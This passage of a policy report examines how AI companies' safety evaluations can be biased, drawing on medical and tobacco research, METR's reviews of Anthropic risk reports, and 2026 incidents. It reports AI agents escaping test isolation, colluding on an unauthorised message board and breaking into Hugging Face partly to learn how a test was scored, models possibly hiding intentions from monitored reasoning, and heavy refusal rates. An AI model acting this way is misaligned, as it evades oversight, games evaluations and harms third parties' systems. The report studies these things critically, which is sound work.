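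None of this shows what the general public believes. A poll on trust in AI companies would help only a little, because someone who distrusts OpenAI may still believe it when it rates a model dangerous. A better survey would show people a company's reassurance about a model, with and without an outside evaluator's agreement, and measure how much the agreement mattered.

The companies' epistemic authority is therefore limited. It is strongest on facts that only they can observe, such as how a model behaved during training or internal use, and publishing those facts extends it by letting other people repeat them. Companies also strongly influence which dangers people discuss, as the blackmail test showed. They have much less authority over the conclusions people draw. Politicians, journalists and competitors regularly reject a company's view of how dangerous its model is, often using evidence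 that the company published.

### Who decides what happens

Companies have more decision authority, but little of it comes from publishing. They decide when to release their models because in most places nobody else has the power to stop them. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies governments have set up to evaluate AI can act on what they find. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority, so in most cases a regulator might not learn that a company had found a serious risk.

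Publishing could in future give companies legal authority over how risk is judged. If lawmakers only require companies to follow their own frameworks, each company will decide, through the framework it publishes, which results should stop a release. OpenAI's playbook could have a similar effect if it became the official method for deciding whether a company had passed. These are only possibilities so far, and the Illinois bill comes closest to an example.

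Governments can also take a decision away from a company, as the US Commerce Department did when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, regardless of what Anthropic had concluded about the model's safeguards. Anthropic may even have lost some control by publishing its findings about Mythos beforehand.

That intervention raised a question about the government's own judgement. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls, and whether Anthropic's system was really different from other AI tools. The newspaper noted that OpenAI had also developed a model with powerful hacking abilities.

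## How a company's incentives differ from those of independent science

The members of Congress who asked what analysis lay behind the export controls wanted evidence that other people could check, which scientists normally have to provide. AI companies write up their safety tests in the style of scientific papers, with methods, sample sizes and margins of error. But their staff have different incentives from university researchers, and those incentives can affect which results reach the public, even if everyone involved is honest.

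### Questions, replication and publication

A university researcher can, within limits, study whatever seems interesting and fundable. At an AI company, the safety framework and release schedule largely determine what staff test. But the freedom of universities is easy to exaggerate. In medicine, Devji and Busse (2017) report in *Cochrane in CORR* that drug and device makers fund six times as many clinical trials as the US federal government does.

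Scientists trust a result more once a rival has reproduced it. Outsiders can repeat an AI company's test of an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. After release, they can test the public version, but its safeguards may interfere with the test, and the company may later change or withdraw the model. Independent checking is often difficult in medicine too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding and lists the data as available to others for only five.

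In most sciences, a negative result (looking for an effect and not finding one) does little for a researcher's career because journals prefer discoveries, so university researchers are tempted to find effects that aren't there. When a company tests its own model for dangerous abilities, it usually needs a negative result to release the model without expensive restrictions, so it is tempted to miss abilities the model has. Outside evaluators face much the same temptation as university researchers, since discovering a danger brings more attention than finding nothing. When an outsider reports more danger than the company did, either could therefore be wrong.

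A company can stop its employees from publishing an unwelcome result, and its contracts often let it stop outside testers too, whereas a university normally can't stop a professor. Some university researchers face similar limits, because agreements that let industry sponsors constrain academic authors are common in drug and device research, according to Devji and Busse. A study's independence therefore depends on who could have blocked it, as well as on where the researchers work.

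Researchers at AI companies also want other scientists to respect them. Many publish papers under their own names and may later work at a university or a rival, so they have a personal reason to avoid claims that others will discredit. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of economic research, discusses the similar case of stock analysts who work for banks that help to sell the stocks they rate. Investors may still listen to these analysts if they sign their work and build a reputation separate from the bank's. Concern for personal reputation is a stronger safeguard in a signed research paper than in a system card, which usually appears under the company's name. It is also a weak safeguard where nobody can check the claim, because an undiscovered mistake doesn't harm its author's reputation.

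### Why silence should count as bad news

If a company can hide a bad result, a careful reader should be suspicious of any missing result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that this suspicion can be enough to make a seller disclose all its information. They assumed that the seller knows the product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but can't lie.

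Suppose, for example, that five AI companies have one model each, with danger scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is the safest. Customers know these five scores and know that every company has measured its own, but they don't know which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model has the average score of 3. This makes the models with scores of 1 and 2 look more dangerous than they are, so their companies publish. The remaining three scores average 4, so the company with a 3 publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 4.5, and the company with a 4 publishes. Customers can then infer that the last company's score is 5, even if it stays silent.

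Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process in which sellers disclose information because buyers treat silence as bad news. It doesn't depend on competition, because even a single seller would have to publish if buyers assumed the worst whenever it didn't. If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, companies would publish their results without a law requiring it.

Something similar happened with car safety. When the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP began publishing ratings in 1997, carmakers complained that its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The programme is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings sell cars.

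Car buyers knew that the test existed and that any manufacturer could take it, but readers of a system card know much less. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure. Publishing must cost nothing, and the firm must always have the information and everyone else must know that it does. Neither condition holds for AI tests, and the second is the bigger problem because readers can't distinguish a company that never tested whether its model helps people build weapons from one that did and disliked the result.

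Readers also have no normal level of detail to compare a document with. When Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports for completeness, four documents from Google DeepMind alone ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. With so much variation, a missing detail may not be significant.

Publishing the details of a hacking test can help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Dranove and Jin explain that when sellers lose something by disclosing their quality, only those above some threshold will disclose it. A company with a mediocre result can then stay silent and let readers assume it had a security reason. Their review lists several other conditions for full voluntary disclosure, including a single scale of quality. AI models have no such scale, so a company could publish only the comparisons its model wins.

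A company may not know which results its audience would welcome. A high score on a hacking test, for example, could attract security companies but alarm a regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), which is about firms in general, argues that a firm may do best to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience prefers.

People often aren't suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent. Players in this role revealed good news and withheld bad news, and those who withheld it guessed fairly accurately how the other players would react. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get very little such feedback, because unpublished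 results rarely come to light later.

Sometimes a whole industry has reason not to disclose its products' harms. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. Some brands are less harmful than others, but a manufacturer that published the long-term harms of its own brand would remind customers that all cigarettes are dangerous. AI companies, by contrast, publish a good deal of bad news about their models, including findings that delayed OpenAI's releases.

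A law that forces companies to publish everything they find would remove some of these problems but could discourage testing. A drug company that has to disclose every result, for example, may run fewer studies of side effects. Dranove and Jin trace this prediction to theoretical work from 1985 and 1994, and the software industry made much the same argument to the US government about AI assessments. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring companies to run certain tests and publish the results, since a company would then gain nothing by not looking.

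### How much a selected result is worth

Accurate information can mislead if someone has selected it. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one furnace costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every number may be right, but the customer still needs to know which furnaces the chart leaves out.

A hypothetical example shows how much selection can matter in a safety test. Suppose testers evaluate 1,000 AI models, 20% of which are dangerous, and pass every model in which they find no sign of danger. A dangerous model passes 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers fail to bring out its abilities, and a safe model passes 95% of the time.

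If each model takes the test once, 80 of the 200 dangerous models and 760 of the 800 safe ones pass. A reader who sees one pass should therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 80 in 840, or about 9.5%.

Now suppose each company runs the test three times and publishes one pass if it gets any. A dangerous model fails all three tries only 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so about 157 of the 200 can report a pass. Almost all of the 800 safe models can too. The probability that a model with a published pass is dangerous is then 157 out of 957, or about 16.4%. The published result looks the same as before, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. With ten tries the probability would be 19.9%, so a pass would be almost worthless, because 20% of all the models are dangerous.

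The full record would be far more informative:

| Passes in three tries | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 34.7% |
| 1 | 93.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |

A company that publishes a single pass could have any of the top three records. The reader has to use 16.4%, even though the company knows whether the figure should be under 2% or over 90%.

Selective publication also hurts honest companies. If readers think that half of all companies run one test and half run three, they should treat every published pass as leaving a 13.2% chance of danger. The chance is only 9.5% for a company that ran one test, but the company can't prove that it ran only one. Honest companies would therefore benefit from a system that recorded every test.

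The example assumes that the three tries are independent, but real tests often aren't. If a dangerous model passes because the testers used the wrong tools, it will probably pass again with the same tools. Extra tries then give the company fewer different results to choose from, so choosing among them does less damage, but repeated passes are also weaker evidence that the model is safe.

A company that tests a model in several set-ups and reports only the highest score is misleading readers if it wants to show that the model is good. The same practice is cautious if the company wants to show that the model is not dangerous, because it reports the result in which the model looked most dangerous. OpenAI's advice to use the strongest credible set-up follows this logic.

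### Selective reporting of benchmarks

The clearest example of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by general quality. A user asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the better answer. The site converts millions of votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let certain companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten between January and March that year, and no academic lab tested any.

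Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much a company could gain from luck alone. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. But a company that can drop the lower score can get a better ranking by chance. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

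Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing the better of two versions is ordinary product development, and it benefits customers if the company sells that version. But the Arena did not guarantee this, because the leaderboard version could differ from the one on sale. Private testing also gave companies more of the questions that users ask. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data used to train models. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks.

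Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained. Their experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because the result doesn't depend on anybody's motives. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

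Companies can also make results hard to compare by changing how they run a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to advertise their models. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then averaged five for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used a different subset, with 477 problems.

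Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without raising or lowering it, but leaving out problems can raise it. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems, and would have failed all 23 that the company left out, would score about 67% on the full set. A three-point difference can determine which company claims first place, but it would rarely change anyone's view of whether a model is dangerous. Letting a model use new tools or reason for longer can change its score much more.

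Such changes can have innocent explanations. In the rush before a launch, a few runs may fail for technical reasons, and staff may report the rest instead of starting again. But a reader who sees only the headline scores can't distinguish progress in the model from a change in the test. OpenAI eventually concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured programming ability.

### Funding effects in medicine and tobacco

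The Arena study shows that companies can benefit from selection, but not how often a sponsor's interests affect published science. Medicine has much better evidence on that question, because most reports of clinical trials state who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which researchers gather trials of a type of drug or device, group them by funding source, and compare how often each group reaches a favourable result. Nobody assigns funding at random, so these comparisons can't completely rule out other explanations, such as companies choosing to sponsor trials of the most promising drugs.

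The largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. It covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer more often found that the product worked and drew favourable conclusions about it. Standard checks for flaws in how researchers run a trial could not explain the difference. The review also examined whether studies' conclusions matched their own results. In the six papers that covered this, agreement was 17% less likely in industry-sponsored studies (margin of error 2% to 30%).

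A sponsored trial can look as rigorous as any other and still be biased. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open medical research, says the review by Lundh and colleagues points to selective reporting of favourable results and to how sponsors frame the question. A company might, for instance, compare its new drug with a weak alternative. The review is firmer about the direction of the effect than about its size. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* points out that nineteen papers had measured how much more effective the sponsored products appeared, but their results varied and Lundh and colleagues could not combine them.

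The study of 409 highly cited trials found a similar pattern more recently. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are high partly because successful trials probably attract more citations.

When an industry has a lot to lose, researchers linked to it may reach conclusions that favor it, as research on tobacco shows. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined whether the conclusions of reviews published between 1980 and 1995 depended on their quality, their authors' affiliations or something else. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, the study found 106 reviews, and those by authors with links to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.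 The figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that the conclusion was 88 times as common. The ratio would be about that high if, for example, 94% of the affiliated authors and 15% of the others had reached that conclusion. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have allowed for the bias.

Industry money doesn't always push results in the industry's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Nine of the 19 studies with industry funding had favourable results, compared with 18 of the 25 without it. With so few studies, the difference could be due to chance. But a company would have good reason to be strict at this stage, because an exaggerated result in rabbits could lead it to waste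 a lot of money on human trials. If that explains the difference, a company's tests are more reliable when it needs the answer for its own decisions than when it uses them to persuade somebody else.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer can bias a safety evaluation in the same ways a drug company can bias a trial, by framing the question, picking the comparison and deciding what to report. For instance, comparing a new model with a badly behaved predecessor makes the new model's behaviour look better, just as comparing a new drug with a weak rival makes the drug look better. The Cochrane review also gives reason not to trust a system card just because its methods look careful.

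Lundh and colleagues had thousands of trials to compare, but nobody can yet measure the funding effect for AI, because companies run most of the tests of their own unreleased models and outsiders often use different tests. Medicine sometimes has this problem too. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reports that one manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the trials of this wound treatment, and that the data were insufficient for definite conclusions about how sponsorship had affected the field. A fair study for AI would need many cases in which a company and an independent evaluator had asked the same question about the same version of a model.

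A drug company usually has to show that its product works, so a badly run trial may hurt the company by missing the benefit. A badly run test for dangerous abilities helps an AI company, because it makes the model look safer. AI safety tests are therefore more like studies of a drug's side effects, where a lack of effort also favours the company.

The tobacco comparison is weaker than the medical one because the tobacco-affiliated authors were denying a harm that threatened the whole industry, while the heads of AI companies often warn about their own technology and may sometimes benefit from the alarm. The odds ratio of 88 shows that authors with a stake in the answer can read the same body of evidence very differently from everyone else, but it can't be used to estimate how much to discount a system card.

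AI companies have a strong reason to test their models accurately that tobacco companies lacked. They run the models inside their own systems, so a model that steals passwords or hides its mistakes can harm the developer first. They therefore need accurate results before they commit to a model. This is a good reason to expect honest internal testing, but it doesn't give companies a reason to publish everything they find.

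AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials. Once a model is on sale, an outsider can often rerun a published benchmark in days, without recruiting patients or waiting years for results. Outsiders could therefore catch mistakes in AI tests faster than in drug trials, if companies release enough detail and keep the tested version available.

### Preregistration and replication

Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan before they see any results. Medicine adopted compulsory registries partly to reduce sponsors' influence, according to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. An AI company could do the same by giving an outside body a dated plan for each important safety test. The plan would specify the model version, the tools and computing power, the number of runs, the pass mark, how the company will count refusals and broken runs, and what it will do if the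 model fails. Afterwards, the company would publish the result of every planned run, including any it abandoned.

With preregistration, readers would know which results ought to exist, which would restore the condition for unravelling that AI tests most clearly lack. In the invented example, a company that registered three tries could no longer report them as one, and a company that registered only one could prove it. Readers could also see whether a company chose its pass mark before or after it saw the score, which is hard to tell from a system card.

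A fixed plan can hinder a good investigation, though. Testers should follow up when they notice something odd, and they may think of a better way to bring out a model's abilities halfway through. Medical researchers can usually add whatever they like to their plan as long as they label the additions, and the same rule would work here. A company would also need to keep some questions secret so that no model could learn the answers in training. It could deposit a sealed copy and open it later.

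Defining what counts as a try is harder. Developers test a model constantly during training, and a rule requiring them to register every quick check would produce too many records for readers to follow or discourage checking. A sensible rule might apply only once the company has a version it seriously intends to release. Even then, the company could try the test informally, learn which set-up gives the answer it wants, and register only that one. The outside body could prevent this by choosing some of the tests itself.

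The medical evidence suggests modest expectations for preregistration. Even when registration is compulsory, sponsors can still influence a study's design, choice of subjects and analysis, and publishing a biased plan does not remove the bias. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol (a full plan of the study) and in 84% of those without one. The gap is small enough to be chance, and a public protocol isn't quite the same as preregistration, but there is no sign that publishing the plan made favourable results rarer.

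Replication can catch some of what preregistration misses. The easiest kind is to score the company's records again, which would reveal marking mistakes but not a badly chosen set-up. Running the same test again on the same model would also show whether the result was luck. Only a new test of the same ability can show whether the original measured the right thing, and it needs the most time and expertise.

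Outside evaluators wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose a company publishes 40 results, four of them wrong, and an evaluator reruns five tests, picked at random after publication. If a rerun always exposes an error, the evaluator has about a 43% chance of catching at least one. A company that doesn't know which tests the evaluator will pick has a reason to be careful with all 40.

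## What outsiders found when they checked companies' assessments

So far, outsiders have checked companies' claims in less systematic ways. They have reviewed risk reports, scored a model on a public benchmark and investigated hacking incidents. Two rivals once tested each other's models. In most of these cases, the company had agreed to the check and influenced what the outsiders could see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

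METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but objected to parts of the argument.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Parts of the argument may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several supporting claims are weak |
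| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | The evidence can't establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment in newer models | The method is questionable, in thezvi's summary |
| November 2026 | Low risk from newer models automating research | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that helps cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They considered nine ways it could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. They argued that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it had done on such tasks, and was unlikely to hold dangerous goals from one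 conversation to the next.

METR spent about two months on its review. Anthropic gave METR the full report, sample data from alignment tests, and a critical review by Anthropic's own staff. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while keeping the intention. The problem came up again in Anthropic's next big report. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* has a heading about the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure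 "quite a lot".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls an objection "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim and "critical" if it would probably change the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant objections and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these by rewriting its report. The final review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, some of them new, and no critical ones.

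Two of the three remaining significant issues concerned what a model might do without writing it down. METR thought Opus 4 could pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, and could learn to recognise a test without mentioning it. Either would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it knew that some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data, were too complex for the model.

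METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That reasoning gets weaker as models become more capable.

The review also relied heavily on Anthropic's honesty. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time of publication. That employee's account roughly matched the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A company determined to deceive its reviewer probably could have. The review was better suited to catching an honest mistake like the one about training pressure, which was discovered only when an outsider asked for details.

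METR (2026) reached a similar view of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March. It found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It also admitted it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

By May 2026, METR was much less satisfied. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

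The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the wording, which described the survey to staff as one of the main ways to decide whether the model had reached the threshold and referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

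Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a company that follows up only with the people who gave the unwelcome answer will bias its survey even without pressing them, because some of the other 11 might have changed their minds in the opposite direction if Anthropic had contacted them too.

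METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. Because Anthropic planned to correct the miscounted answer, METR published one review of the original report and another of the corrected version it expected, and told readers to rely on the first. Readers can therefore still see what the mistake was, whereas readers of the 2025 review can see only how many issues METR had dropped.

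METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. By the end of the year, this had become the main point of disagreement.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters) that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a point METR had pressed in both of its earlier reviews of sabotage risk.

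METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR had a private version and extensive internal data.

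METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Doubling the pace was roughly the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, which the company has since updated.

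METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company's development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's figure, because Anthropic compared its research speed in the summer with how fast it would have gone without AI, while METR compared the autumn with the year before. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

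This disagreement matters more in practice than METR's earlier ones because the thresholds in a company's policy determine what precautions it must take. A company can misjudge whether its models have crossed one of those thresholds even if it is right that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's public models and published their results at the same time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes simulated scenarios about misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. The companies gave each other temporary access with some safety filters relaxed.

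None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions about drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious about misuse but were often sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

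These tests weren't designed to check a particular published claim, so they provide less evidence about the accuracy of system cards than METR's reviews do. They also don't show which company's models were safer overall. Declining to answer 70% of the time is cautious when the model would otherwise be wrong, but it makes the model much less useful to people who need a correct answer.

A rival makes a good tester in some ways because it has the staff and computing power that most evaluators lack, and a commercial reason to find faults. But when two companies test each other, each has a reason to be lenient, since the other is about to publish a report on its models. There is no evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic held back. The arrangement was fragile, though, and Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, which both companies described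 as unrelated to the tests.

Both companies also warned that simulated scenarios did not accurately reflect how their products behaved. At the time, the parents of a 16-year-old boy were suing OpenAI over his death, claiming that ChatGPT had confirmed his suicidal thoughts. Evidence about such cases comes from real conversations, which a rival running simulations doesn't see.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

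The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was about what a model could do under the best conditions. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all solvable by humans. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that its score was close to the maximum.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra that day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between companies. It scored 99.9% on another harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing the information it works with.

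OpenAI's claim is true only of the second score. The standard score is the right one for choosing between models from different companies, because otherwise the comparison would include the companies' software. The higher score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's help. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety evaluation, but if a test of hacking or biology produced the same gap, an official who relied on the independent score, here 62.7%, would underestimate the danger.

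### The hacking incidents of 2026

The companies and their reviewers already knew about the general danger behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's pilot report had covered the risks of a model escaping the company's control and of one operating inside the company without permission. In January 2025, METR had argued that testing models just before release isn't enough, according to its list of publications. But the companies did not expect the danger to arise during their own safety tests.

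| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI | 21 July |
| Claude models got into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, searching its test records | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another system | January 2026 | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | 9 September |

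Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI then told the public within about a day. Anthropic did not notice its earliest case for seven months, but published it within weeks of finding it. Anadolu Agency dates the tests behind the other three cases to April. In the two cases with the clearest dates, most of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong. A system card may therefore mention no incidents because the company has not yet discovered them.

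Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. The search missed some transcripts, which the company came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. METR's involvement therefore exposed a problem before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a sensible check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate how many a search like this would miss.

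The January incident also weakens one of METR's arguments. In March, METR based some of its confidence about Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of the model had already broken into a real system during a test, and nobody knew. METR's statement was accurate because it was about the public version, but a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records thoroughly.

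Outside evaluators can also have accidents when testing models. The same outside partner had built all four tests in which Claude got into real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Any additional organisations that test dangerous models will need to be able to contain them.

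On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but only people with access to the agents' messages and reasoning could investigate why. A company can investigate its own agents, but it has an interest in whether the public sees the cause as a software mistake or as a model with bad goals. Anthropic later partly retracted a letter to Congress about its own incidents, which is a good reason to seek an outside assessment as well as the company's own.

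These incidents cast doubt on some of the protections behind the companies' ratings of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's August report counts the isolation of models during tests as one such protection, but a configuration mistake had been enough to defeat it. The incidents don't refute the ratings themselves, since a break-in at a software platform is far from a catastrophe.

### California's suit against OpenAI

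On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. His office said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents into other people's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also claims that unsafe testing made the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government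 websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still useful because a single attack can't show how often a company loses control of its agents. But readers can't tell how serious the other cases were. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI did not provide detailed information about dozens of them.

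OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents partly support the last point. But OpenAI could still be partly at fault for a common problem, and California's case depends on whether the company took proper precautions and told the truth about them.

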